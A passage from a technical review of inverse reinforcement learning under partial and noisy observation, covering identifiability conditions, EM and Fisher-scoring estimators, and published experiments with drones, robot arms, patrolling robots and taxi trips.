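A sensor with m signals gives only m − 1 independent frequencies, because the frequencies sum to one, so it cannot determine more than m − 1 independent weights. If every number of features from one to nine occurs equally often with every number of signals from two to ten, 45 of the 81 combinations, or 56 percent, meet this condition. The close match with 57 percent is partly luck, because random features can duplicate one another, some of the sensors had a fixed number of signals, and the solver sometimes missed the best solution.

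However, the count also explains why most errors were high below six signals. With five signals or fewer, most numbers of features fail the test, and with six or more, most pass. Bogert and Kothe also compared their method with a two-step alternative, which first picks the highest-entropy distribution that fits the signals and then fits the features to it. In the three-outcome example, the alternative estimates the first probability as 0.4375 instead of 0.75, and its final answer predicts the first signal 84 percent of the time instead of 90. With fewer than six features, where most combinations of signals and features pass the test, the median error of their method was many orders of magnitude smaller than that of the alternative.

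A problem can pass the test and still have more than one answer. The three positions, for example, have one weight and one independent frequency but allow two answers. Even when the answer is unique, finding it may take a lot of data. With four signals and two features, the method needed about 65,000 samples before it was significantly more accurate than the rival method.

### What consecutive readings add

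A recording of several steps contains the order of the readings as well as their frequencies. Suppose the agent passes the fork every day, and its choice may depend on the road it took the day before. The sensor reports "left" on 70 percent of days, so the agent goes left on 80 percent of days. It may go left with probability 0.8 whatever it did the day before, or with probability 0.9 after a left turn and 0.4 after a right turn. Both policies give the same daily frequencies.

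The two policies can be told apart by looking at pairs of consecutive days. Two "left" reports in a row occur 49 percent of the time under the first policy and 51 percent under the second. The sensor multiplies the real difference by 0.5 for each of the two days, where 0.5 is the gap between its rates of 0.8 and 0.3. Dividing the observed difference by 0.5 twice gives a real difference of 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. Two real left turns in a row occur 64 percent of the time under the first policy, so they occur 0.64 + 0.08 = 72 percent of the time under the second. The second policy's chance of a left turn after a left turn is therefore 0.72/0.80 = 0.9.

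The calculation works for any number of states. Let M hold the probabilities of each pair of consecutive readings, and F the probabilities of each pair of consecutive states. If the sensor depends only on the current state,

M = A·F·Aᵀ

If the columns of A are linearly independent, the observer can invert this relation and recover F. Dividing each row of F by its sum gives the probability of each next state.

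Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2017), in *Asymptotically Efficient Identification of Known-Sensor Hidden Markov Models*, turn this into an estimator. They find the valid F that best reproduces the observed pairs. This problem is convex, so it has no false local optima. If A has full rank and every transition has positive probability, the estimate converges to the truth as the recording grows. The estimate doesn't use any extra information in longer sequences, so they refine it with one step of Newton's method on the likelihood. For large samples, the result is as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate. An observer with such a sensor could also use the pairs to choose a starting point for EM.

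Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, follow a similar plan for continuous states. They use the observation model and the dynamics to estimate averages over the agent's states and actions, and then fit the agent's costs to these. (Even an observer who does not know the sensor can recover the model from triples of readings under similar rank conditions, up to the names of the states, according to *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013).)

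A does not always need full rank, because the known dynamics can also help identify the agent's hidden states. Suppose a corridor has two hidden cells in a row, and the camera returns a blank for both, so their columns in A are identical. If the agent can move only one cell at a time, and it disappears at one end and comes out at the other three steps later, it must have passed through the first cell and then the second.

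Full rank can also be too weak a condition to be useful, because columns that are nearly dependent still count as independent. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a number, the smallest singular value of A. This is the factor by which the sensor scales differences in the worst case. It is about 0.50 for the fork's usual sensor, 0.09 for the sensor with rates of 0.75 and 0.65, and zero for the broken one. With the second sensor, the observer can still identify the policy, but needs about 23 times as many reports as with the usual sensor to reach the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues study agents that learn to act on poor observations, and prove that such an agent needs only a polynomial number of samples if the smallest singular value is not too close to zero. When there are more states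 than signals, they apply the condition to sequences of several readings.

Several independent readings of the same state can also restore the missing rank. With two possible signals and k readings, the count of the first signal contains all the information about the state, and it has k + 1 possible values. The observer can therefore distinguish mixtures of up to k + 1 states if each state produces the first signal at a different rate. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) uses this to construct problems in which k readings are too few and k + 1 are enough. Repeated readings cannot help in the three-outcome example, because the first and third outcomes have the same rate.

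### From states to actions

Suppose the observer now knows exactly how often each state follows each other state. The policy must satisfy

P(s′|s) = Σₐ P(a|s)·T(s′|s,a)

This has the same form as A·w = y, with the policy in place of w and the transition probabilities in place of the sensor. The policy in state s is therefore unique if no action's distribution over next states is a combination of the others'. This condition always fails when two actions have identical effects. For example, an agent in the corner of a grid stays where it is if it walks into either wall, so the observer learns how often it stayed but not which wall it walked into. Readings that depend on the action, such as the sound of the bump, could distinguish the two actions.

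An observer can learn the policy even if it can never be sure which action the agent took. Suppose the agent has two actions, which lead to the market with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. If it reaches the market 55 percent of the time, it uses each action half the time. After any one arrival at the market, however, the probability that it took the first action is only 0.82. If there is also a third action that leads to the market with probability 0.55, the policy is no longer identifiable, because an agent that always used the third action would reach the market just as often.

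Some methods for imitating an agent from its states alone do try to infer each action from a pair of states. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) objects that

P(a|s,s′) ∝ T(s′|s,a)·P(a|s)

so the inference again requires the unknown policy, except when each action has one certain result and no two actions share it. *MobILE* (2021) points out that deterministic transitions are not enough by themselves, because two actions may lead to the same next state. EM does not need to identify each action in this way, and the answer is unique if the transition probabilities are independent in the sense above.

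States the agent never visits are a separate problem, because no observation depends on what it would do there. A softmax policy eventually tries every action, so unlimited data would cover every state the agent can reach, but a finite recording may miss many of them.

A reward with few features can fill both kinds of gap. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, an unrestricted policy has 300 free parameters, three for each cell. If the reward is a weighted sum of six features, the observer needs to learn only six weights, and can then use soft value iteration to compute the policy in every cell, including those the agent never entered. If the readings contain more than six independent frequencies, the observer can partly check the choice of features, because the wrong features will usually fail to reproduce all the frequencies. This check covers only behaviour that affects the readings.

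Suppose the left road at the fork has two lanes and the sensor cannot distinguish them. If the only feature is going left, both lanes have the same reward and the softmax model gives them equal probability. With p = 0.80, each lane gets 0.40. An agent who almost always uses the inner lane would produce the same reports, so the observer could not detect the preference. The estimated weight also depends on whether the observer counts the lanes as one action or two. With two, 2e^θ/(2e^θ + 1) = 0.8, so θ = log 2 instead of log 4.

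### From policy to reward

The transformation from r to r′ at the start of the report showed that different rewards can give the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that there are no other cases for a softmax agent in a known environment with an infinite horizon. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward produces the policy P(a|s) and has v as its soft value function:

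r(s,a) = log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)|s,a]

On the grid, a general reward has 400 numbers, one for each cell and action. The policy fixes 300 of these, and the 100 values of v are free.

The observer cannot separate what the agent likes now from what it expects to get later. Suppose the left road leads to a market and the agent goes left 80 percent of the time. With no discounting, the rewards for the road and the market must add up to log 4, but either could be zero. Now suppose the left road leads to the market only half the time and otherwise to a dead end worth nothing. An agent that likes only the road still goes left 80 percent of the time, but one that likes only the market goes left 67 percent of the time.

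Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. An observer that sees the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities can recover the reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. A deadline can similarly help an observer of a single agent, because the agent's behaviour changes as less time remains. For instance, suppose actions have deterministic results, and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. If the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the reward for the final state, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to recover the rest of the reward up to a constant.

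Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what different kinds of data reveal about the reward. An agent that always takes an optimal action reveals much less than a softmax agent. At the fork, an agent that always goes left could have any positive θ, so the observer cannot determine the scale of the reward. A softmax agent reveals the scale, since doubling θ from log 4 raises p from 0.80 to 0.94. This holds only if the observer knows the softmax temperature, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

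Letting the reward depend on where an action leads adds another ambiguity. Suppose the left road leads to the market or the dead end with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the market and 0 for the dead end then give the same policy as a reward of 1 for each. If the road later always leads to the dead end, taking it earns 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new environment. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

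More recent work mostly extends these results or adds a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, even in very general state spaces, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping (the change from r to r′) and arbitrary changes where the agent never goes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity or low rank to choose among the rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one standard reward from that set and studies how well it can be estimated from data. Observers who use the same rule are trying to estimate the same reward, but it need not be the agent's true reward.

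*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that depend on what the agent has already done. A reward machine is a small diagram of nodes that tracks progress through a task, such as visiting rooms A, B, C and D in order. The observer sees the agent's position and knows its action probabilities, but sees neither the rewards nor the current node. If the agent behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. A logic solver searches for the smallest machine that is consistent with all such differences. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain finite length are enough to recover the machine, except that machines producing the same behaviour cannot be distinguished. They assume that the observer knows the action probabilities exactly for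 those histories, and leave the effect of estimating them from data to later work.

An observer who only wants to predict the agent in the same environment does not need to resolve the ambiguity in the reward, because every remaining reward gives the same policy. The ambiguities in the states and actions, however, do affect the policy.

### Converging to the starting point

The broken sensor's reports do not depend on the agent's turn, so every p is a fixed point and EM stops in the first round at its starting value. Nothing in the output reveals the failure. EM takes dozens of rounds to converge with the usual sensor, so it appears to work better with the broken one. The fit is also equally good, since the 70 reports of "left" and 30 of "right" have a log-likelihood of −61.09 under every p, the same value that the usual sensor gives at its best estimate.

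The failure is harder to notice when the readings contain some information. Return to the three outcomes and use two features, one marking the first outcome and one marking the second, so that the model allows any distribution with positive probabilities. The first and third outcomes have the same sensor rates, so each E-step multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their ratio never changes:

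| Starting probabilities | Final probabilities |
|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.438, 0.125, 0.438) |
| (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.656, 0.125, 0.219) |
| (0.100, 0.200, 0.700) | (0.109, 0.125, 0.766) |

In each run the estimates change, the likelihood rises and the final distribution predicts the signals exactly. An observer who did only the first run might conclude that the first and third outcomes are equally common, but that conclusion would be due entirely to the starting point.

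### Testing for ambiguity

The observer can look for such directions by computing the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how sharply the readings respond to small changes in the weights. For the log-linear model with deterministic transitions, its entry for features k and l is

J_kl = Σ_ω P(ω) · (E[φₖ|ω] − E[φₖ]) · (E[φₗ|ω] − E[φₗ])

The E-step already computes the conditional averages E[φₖ|ω], so the matrix takes little extra work to compute. It measures how much the inferred feature totals vary from one reading to the next. At the fork with p = 0.80, the inferred chance of a left turn is 0.914 after "left" and 0.533 after "right", which gives J = 0.030 per report. With 100 reports, the standard error of θ is about 0.57. With the broken sensor, both chances equal p, so J is zero.

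With several weights, the observer checks whether J has full rank. If it does not, there is a direction v with vᵀJv = 0. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes small changes along such a direction as undetectable in the observed data to second order. For the three outcomes, at the end of the first run in the table, the direction is v = (2, 1). The E-step average of 2φ₁ + φ₂ is 1 after either signal, so neither signal gives any information about this combination. The observer should then check whether moving θ along v changes the policy. If it only reshapes the reward, as in the change from r to r′, predictions in the same environment are unaffected.

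*Parameter identifiability and redundancy* (2008) quotes the theorem behind this test, which the economist Thomas Rothenberg proved in 1971. If the rank of J is constant nearby and some minor conditions hold, the weights are locally identifiable exactly when J has full rank. The test doesn't detect distant alternatives, such as the mirror-image answer at the three positions. The constant-rank condition also matters, because at θ = 0 in that example J is zero even though no other θ gives the same readings.

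For a general hidden Markov model, whose sensor is also unknown, *Efficient Bayesian estimation and use of cut posterior* (2022) proves that the Fisher information is non-singular if the transition and sensor matrices both have full rank. Singularity is hard to check numerically because rounding errors make it difficult to tell a tiny eigenvalue from zero. Zubia and Jansen describe an alternative by the statistician Diana Cole that computes the rank symbolically. A naive version would have to list exponentially many probabilities.

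Restarts can find distant alternatives that the Fisher information does not detect. If two runs predict the same reading frequencies but return different policies, the readings do not determine the policy. The observer should compare policies instead of weights, since different weights may give the same policy. The starting points must also vary, because a hundred runs from θ = 0 with the broken sensor would all return p = 0.5. Runs can also return different policies because they have not yet converged, so they need more rounds before the observer draws a conclusion.

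Bogert and Kothe report that their solver's result depended partly on its starting values. Keeping only the solution with the highest entropy, as they did, discards this evidence of ambiguity. They also suggest measuring the ambiguity by comparing the highest and lowest entropy among the solutions that fit. For the three outcomes, with no restriction from the features, these are 0.98 and 0.38, so the sensor may have lost up to 0.61 units of information about how concentrated the true distribution is.

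If the tests reveal an ambiguity, a second sensor may remove it, provided it responds differently along the directions that the first one misses. For the three outcomes, any sensor with different rates for the first and third would work. In Bogert and Kothe's random problems, adding a second random sensor with the same number of signals reduced the average error for every number of features and signals they tried. Many runs with high error became nearly exact, but some did not improve. Two sensors with m signals each supply at least 2(m − 1) frequencies in general, so many more problems pass the counting test.

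An observer who can influence the agent can also use incentives to learn about it. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, study a leader who sees an agent through a noisy sensor and wants to know which of several known types it is. The leader chooses extra rewards for certain actions so that the types respond in visibly different ways, weighing the information gained against the cost. In simulated grids with uncertain movement, this identified the type more accurately and efficiently than watching without incentives. The method works for the same reason as Cao and colleagues' second environment, but it still needs a sensor that responds to the agent's behaviour. At the fork with the broken sensor, paying the agent to turn right every day would not change the reports.

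## How well has it worked, and do other methods do better?

Most tests of EM use simulated agents, because researchers can calculate the inverse learning error only if they know the true reward. They usually sum the loss over every possible starting state, so larger problems tend to produce larger errors, and errors from different problems are not comparable. Within one problem, it is more useful to check whether a method's error goes to zero as recordings accumulate or levels off above zero.

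### A fugitive under the trees

In 2016, Bogert and colleagues tested EM under occlusion with the drone and the fugitive. The fugitive crosses a grid of 3 by 4 sectors towards a safe one. Its reward has one feature that penalises every move, one for reaching the safe sector, and one for entering a penalty sector next to it. The drone received up to 50 trajectories of five steps, and each published point is the mean of 100 runs.

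They compared EM with two other methods. One applies ordinary maximum entropy learning to the visible steps and ignores the rest. The other, published by Bogert and Doshi in 2014, also uses only the visible states, but it searches over whole policies instead of following the gradient, so it can still find weights for most features. It works only if the same sectors are hidden in every trajectory.

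With no forest, EM performed the same as the ordinary method, as it should when nothing is hidden, and the 2014 method did slightly better than both. With a fixed forest, the ordinary method's error stayed well above zero, while EM and the 2014 method both reached zero. The difference between EM and the ordinary method was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This test shows that EM is better than ignoring the gaps, but not that it is better than the 2014 method. EM's advantage over that method is that it applies more widely. When the forest changed from one trajectory to the next, only EM could run, so there were no results from the other two methods to compare with its good results.

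### Sorting balls with a hidden grip

The ball-sorting test used a real robot arm. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half of the balls were soft clay, and the person's grip was hidden. Each method learned from one such session, and the arm then sorted 24 balls. For comparison, the researchers also gave the ordinary method the data with the grips filled in.

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
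|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method, hidden grips ignored | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| 2014 method, visible part only | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary method, grips revealed | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary method had no observations of the grip, so its learned weights for handling each type of ball gently stayed at zero. The arm drops balls more often with a gentle grip (17 percent of moves, compared with 11 percent for a firm one), so with no reward for gentleness it gripped every ball firmly and deformed 11 of the 12 clay balls. With the 2014 method, the arm used the right grip for red clay balls, but it gripped green clay balls firmly and hard balls gently. With EM, the arm used the right grip for all four types after four rounds.

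The drop counts are less informative. At those drop rates, the right grips would produce about three drops in 24 balls on average, so the difference between one drop and three could easily be luck.

EM also came close to missing its perfect score. Its weight for handling red clay balls gently was 0.37, but for green ones it was only 0.0109, whereas the method with the grips revealed gave both about 0.5. A gentle grip raises the risk of a drop by 6 percentage points, and EM's reward for placing a green ball in its bin was 0.165. If a drop loses that reward, a gentle grip lowers the expected reward by about 0.0099, just under the 0.0109 that EM assigned to handling a green ball gently. On this rough calculation, a slightly different recording could have led the arm to crush the green balls as well.

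### Listening to a patrolling robot

Shahryari and Doshi tested EM on two problems with noisy readings. In the first, a simulated robot uses only the sound of a drone's propellers to learn the routine the drone follows as it guards a corridor. The drone can fly forward, turn round or hover, and its actions succeed 90 percent of the time. The researchers compared EM with a method that picks the most likely reading of each sound separately. The two were equally accurate when there was little noise. Both became less accurate as noise increased, but EM did so more slowly.

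In the second problem, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without being seen by another robot on patrol. It tracks the patroller with a range finder when the patroller is in view and with a microphone when it is not. In simulation, EM with both sensors had a lower inverse learning error than EM with the range finder alone, so even noisy sound contained useful information.

Results for the number of successful simulated attacks were more mixed. Shahryari and Doshi found that most-likely decoding succeeded more often than EM when the sound was very clear (a signal-to-noise ratio above 25). This is probably because each run was limited to 30 minutes, and decoding is faster because it avoids the repeated E-steps. EM also has little to correct when the sound is that clear, since almost all readings identify the right state.

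They also ran each method ten times on physical robots, with 30 minutes to observe, learn and attack. EM succeeded in 7 runs, most-likely decoding in 4, and attacking at a random time in 1. If EM and decoding had the same chance of success, a difference at least this large would occur 37 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). For EM against random attacks, the figure is 2 percent. The physical runs are therefore good evidence that EM learned something about the patrol, but weak evidence that it learned more than decoding did.

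### A tracker that misses signals

Bogert and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2022 with the radio-tracked fugitive, who is heading for one of two possible safe houses on a map with 11 states. The tower returns one of 12 readings, one for each state plus a blank for a missed signal. At the low noise setting, most readings point to the true state or one near it. At the high setting, they are spread over most of the map. The averages come from 800 trials with low noise and 160 with high.

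Uncertain maximum entropy is an EM method for noisy readings. Its developers compared it with three methods that use less of what the observer knows about the sensor.

| Method | Treatment of blanks | Treatment of other readings | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain maximum entropy | Weighs every state by the sensor model | Weighs every state by the sensor model | Learns accurately | Learns accurately |
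| EM for hidden data only | Fills them in | Takes them as exact | Improves, then stops at a fairly high error | Barely improves after the first few trajectories |
| Discarding blanks | Drops them | Takes them as exact | Stops improving very early | Barely improves after the first few trajectories |
| Most-likely decoding | Places the fugitive at the wrong safe house | Picks the likeliest state | Never improves | Barely improves after the first few trajectories |

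The second row is the most informative, because that method also uses EM. It uses the current policy to fill in missing readings, but it treats the readings it does have as true positions, and this stopped it from learning the right behaviour even with low noise. EM therefore does not protect against noise if the observer leaves the noise out of the model.

Neither noise experiment tested a stronger kind of decoding, which uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable whole path. Such a path cannot jump across the map, but the observer would still be treating a guess as certain, so the results would probably still be biased. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of EM's advantage comes from keeping the probabilities and how much from taking the agent's possible movements into account.

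### Following the slope of the likelihood

The observer can also maximise the likelihood of the readings without EM. The slope of log P_θ(ω) is

∂ log P_θ(ω)/∂θₖ = Σ_X P(ω|X) · [∂P_θ(X)/∂θₖ] / P_θ(ω)

The derivative of any function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm. Applying this to P_θ(X), and then using Bayes' rule, gives

∂ log P_θ(ω)/∂θₖ = Σ_X P_θ(X|ω) · ∂ log P_θ(X)/∂θₖ

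This is Fisher's identity. Averaged over the readings, the right side is the slope of Q(θ,θ′) at θ = θ′, which the E-step already supplies. Direct gradient ascent therefore has the same stationary points as EM with the direct M-step, although if Q has several peaks, an M-step that finds the highest one may jump away from a stationary point. So switching methods does not help at the three positions or with a broken sensor.

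The two approaches differ in speed. At the fork, the slope per report is the inferred share of left turns minus p. From θ = 0 this is 0.576 − 0.5 = 0.076. An observer who divides it by the Fisher information J, which is 0.063 at that point, takes a step of 1.2. This method is called Fisher scoring, and it can be much faster than EM:

| Step | θ with Fisher scoring | θ with EM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
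| 1 | 1.200 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 1.377 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 0.724 |

Fisher scoring reaches the answer, log 4, to three decimal places in three steps, whereas EM is still at 1.251 after ten rounds. The missing information that slows EM down has no effect on Fisher scoring's steps. With the sensor that reports "left" at rates of 0.75 and 0.65, EM needs about 280 rounds for each decimal place. If 73 of that sensor's 100 reports are "left", the best estimate is again p = 0.80 and Fisher scoring takes the same three steps as in the table, though reaching the estimate sooner does not make it more certain.

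Fisher scoring can overshoot. From θ = 5, it jumps to about −24, because the likelihood is nearly flat there and J is tiny. The observer has to check after each step that the likelihood has risen, and try a shorter step if it has not. EM with exact steps needs no such check, so it is sensible to run a few rounds of EM and then switch to Fisher scoring.

### Adding up every missing route

The next method follows the slope of the likelihood when the record has a gap of unknown length. For example, a taxi's satellite signal may disappear on one street and return on another, with no record of how many streets the taxi used in between. To calculate the likelihood, the observer has to add up the probabilities of all the routes that connect the two streets. There may be infinitely many, since a taxi can drive in circles.

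Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, replace this sum with a system of linear equations. As a small example, suppose a driver at junction A goes to C or B with equal probability. From B, the driver goes to C with probability 0.6, back to A with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves the area. Write x_A and x_B for the chances of reaching C from each junction. Then

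x_A = 0.5 + 0.5·x_B

x_B = 0.6 + 0.2·x_A

The solution is x_A = 0.89, and it includes every possible number of loops between A and B.

For a whole network, let P be the matrix of probabilities P(s′|s) of moving from one state to the next under the current policy, with trips ending at their destination. The n-step probabilities are the entries of Pⁿ, so the sum over routes of every length is

C = I + P + P² + … = (I − P)⁻¹

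The entry C(u,v) is the total probability of all routes from u to v. If trips can pass v more than once, it is the expected number of visits to v, which may exceed one. One such system covers all the gaps in trips with the same destination, and differentiating it gives the slope of the likelihood. The number of systems grows with the number of features and destinations, but not with the number of gaps.

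Mai and colleagues tested this on 1,832 real taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, with four features: travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link. They deleted a continuous stretch from each trip, learned a reward from what was left, and measured how probable the complete trips were under that reward. They repeated this ten times for each share of missing links. When less than 40 percent of the links were missing, all the methods did about equally well. As the share rose to 90 percent, the linear-system method became clearly better than the others, and EM did worse than ignoring the gaps.

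That last result reflects the E-step used in this test more than EM itself. To save time, the researchers considered only connecting routes of up to 5 or up to 8 links, and left out any gap that no such route could bridge. When 90 percent of the links are missing, a 20-link trip has a gap of about 16 links. The truncated search then finds either no route or only unusually short ones, and EM learns from these as though no others were possible.

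The linear systems would in fact allow an exact E-step. Within a gap from u to v, the expected number of moves from s to s′ is

C(u,s) · P(s′|s) · C(s′,v) / C(u,v)

Fisher's identity implies that EM with this E-step would have the same stationary points as the method of Mai and colleagues. The experiment therefore compares an exact sum with a truncated one. It is a good argument for the linear systems, which an observer could also use inside EM.

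Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, extended the method to the route-choice models that economists use. In some of these, the hidden influences on a driver vary more on some roads than on others, so the value of each road no longer solves a linear system. A linear system can still handle gaps in the observed trips, because adding up the possible routes requires only the probability of each turn. The linear method again recovered missing information better than EM with sampled routes in tests with data from a real network.

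The method treats every recorded link as exact, so it does not handle noisy readings. It also needs the values of the roads to be finite, which can fail if driving in circles carries almost no penalty. The 2019 paper proves that it is enough for the network to have no loops or for the rewards to be sufficiently negative. A road network with U-turns has loops but can still meet the second condition, so later critics overstated the restriction when they wrote that the method requires a network without loops.

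### Adding a prior

Those critics, Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, propose a method that handles both gaps and noise. "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, which means choosing the weights that are most probable given the data and a prior belief about them. "Marginal" means that the method sums over everything hidden. It looks for the θ that maximises

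log P(θ) + Σ log Σ_X P(ω|X)·P_θ(X)

where the first sum runs over the recordings and P(θ) is the prior, a bell curve for each weight. The second part is the same kind of log-likelihood that EM climbs. The method climbs the total by gradient ascent, so it is close to the direct approach above with a prior added. It also derives the policy differently, by applying the softmax formula to ordinary optimal values instead of soft ones.

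The prior fixes the earlier problem of infinite estimates. If the sensor at the fork reports "left" 85 times out of 100, the likelihood is highest at an infinite θ. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the best θ is 2.25, which corresponds to p = 0.90. The prior also adds some bias in ordinary cases. With 70 reports of "left", it lowers the estimate of p from 0.80 to 0.75. With the broken sensor, every run gives the centre of the prior, p = 0.5, because the readings still contribute nothing to the estimate.

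Suresh and Doshi first tested marginal MAP on a 4 by 4 grid with a fugitive, where the drone's camera has a 30 percent chance of reporting the wrong sector when the fugitive reaches the goal. They used batches of ten trajectories and hid between 10 and 40 percent of the steps. They compared it with an earlier version of EM, to which they added a sensor model. Marginal MAP had a much lower inverse learning error than EM, especially with noise, but EM was slightly faster. A third method, which ignored both the noise and the gaps, did worst.

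In the second test, a robot arm watched a person remove blemished onions from a conveyor belt, in 12 recordings averaging 135 steps each. The model had 48 states, five actions and six features. People walking past blocked the camera for only about four steps per recording, so the main difficulty was noise. The researchers estimated that the vision software was wrong about 30 percent of the time. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

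| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Blemished onions left on the belt | 7 | 9 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the belt | 18 | 15 |
| Precision (share of binned onions that were blemished) | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall (share of blemished onions that reached the bin) | 0.767 | 0.64 |

The columns add up to 30 blemished onions in the first case and 25 in the second, so the two policies did not face the same mix. This accounts for little of the difference, since marginal MAP would have had a precision of about 0.88 with 25 onions of each kind and the same error rates. The vision software is a more serious problem, because it also guided the arm during sorting. Some of the mistakes may have come from misclassified onions rather than from the policy, and the counts do not distinguish between them.

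Marginal MAP was also more than ten times as fast as EM on this problem. It may lose this advantage when gaps are long, because it searches forwards and backwards from the ends of a gap for readings that could fill it, and the worst-case search time grows exponentially with the gap's length. This search seems avoidable. The probabilities of all the readings a sensor might have given in a blocked step add up to one, so the forward pass of a hidden Markov model can skip those readings, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

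It is unclear why marginal MAP was more accurate. Two methods that maximise similar likelihoods should give similar estimates, so the gap must come from the prior, the policy formula, sampling error in the E-step, or local maxima. The prior may well have helped, because on the grid it was centred on −1 for every weight, which was a good guess for two of the three true weights (−0.5, −1 and 0.1). EM can use a prior too, if the M-step maximises Q(θ,θ′) + log P(θ) instead of Q alone. Comparing marginal MAP with that version would show whether the summation or the prior made the difference.

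### Learning without a list of states

All the methods so far need a table of transition probabilities, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses a simulator instead and trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's recorded steps from steps that the observer's policy network produces in the simulator. The policy network learns to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the agent's. If training succeeds, the observer can read an estimate of the reward from the discriminator. Noise in the recordings may make this estimate wrong, because the discriminator can learn to recognise the noise instead of the agent's behaviour.

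Shrestha (2025), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, showed that noise makes the adversarial method perform worse. Shrestha then recast the problem as maximising the likelihood of noisy data, and combined adversarial learning with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations. Both combinations recovered the reward effectively in four standard simulated environments from OpenAI's Gym collection, but were less effective at reproducing the agent's behaviour.

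In the small problems above, the policy is normally easier to learn than the reward, because many rewards lead to the same policy. The observer can also compute the exact policy for any reward in those problems. In a large environment, the policy needs separate training, which can fail even with a good reward, and this may be part of the explanation. Shrestha's approach could still help an observer who wants a reward to reuse elsewhere, but there is less reason to use it for predicting the agent.

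### Small problems, known models and few outsiders

The fugitive problems have between 11 and 16 states, the onion line has 48, and the ball-sorting task has 384. In all of them the observer was given the transition probabilities, and in the simulated noise tests it also had the exact sensor model that generated the readings. Such tests can show that the algorithms work as the theory predicts, but they are much less informative about sensors whose noise nobody has measured. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) have since begun to estimate the sensor model from data.

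Nearly all of the comparisons also come from people who designed one of the methods. Doshi is an author of the 2016, 2017 and 2022 papers on EM and of the marginal MAP paper. This overlap has one advantage, which is that Bogert supplied the EM program for the onion test, so the baseline was probably competent. Mai and colleagues are the main outsiders, and they tested EM with a search that cut off long routes. No group without a method of its own has run exact EM, direct gradient ascent and marginal MAP on the same data with the same prior. So far, the evidence supports modelling the noise and the gaps much more strongly than it supports any one algorithm for doing so.

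Tests on larger problems have come slowly. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *I2RL*, tested their session-by-session version of EM on patrolling problems of several sizes, with simulated and physical robots and much of the patrol out of sight. It significantly outperformed both learning from all the data at once and a rival method that imitates the agent online. But the 2019 road network, with 7,288 links, is still the largest state space in any of these comparisons with EM.

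Some of the newest work applies similar ideas to other hidden quantities. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), the observer sees every state and action, but the agent switches between several rewards, and EM infers which one it is following at each step. Refitting each reward is quick because a solver finds it by least squares.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses cases where the agent used information that is missing from the record. For example, a doctor may treat two patients with identical charts differently because one of them looks worse. The method adds a hidden factor to each trajectory and finds the smallest perturbation that would explain such inconsistent actions. The missing information need not actually have this simple form. If a small perturbation is enough, the observer can more confidently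 use the record to evaluate or learn new policies. If a large one is needed, the record probably lacks something that mattered to the agent.

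## What if the observer's model of the sensor or the world is unknown or wrong?

So far, the observer at the fork has known that its sensor reports "left" after 30 percent of right turns. Suppose it instead believes the figure is 20 percent. It has still received 70 reports of "left" out of 100, so it solves 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.7 and gets p = 0.83 instead of 0.80. If it believes the figure is 50 percent, it solves 0.5 + 0.3p = 0.7 and gets p = 0.67.

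| Believed chance of "left" after a right turn | Estimated p | Estimated θ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 | −61.09 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.80 | 1.39 | −61.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −61.09 |
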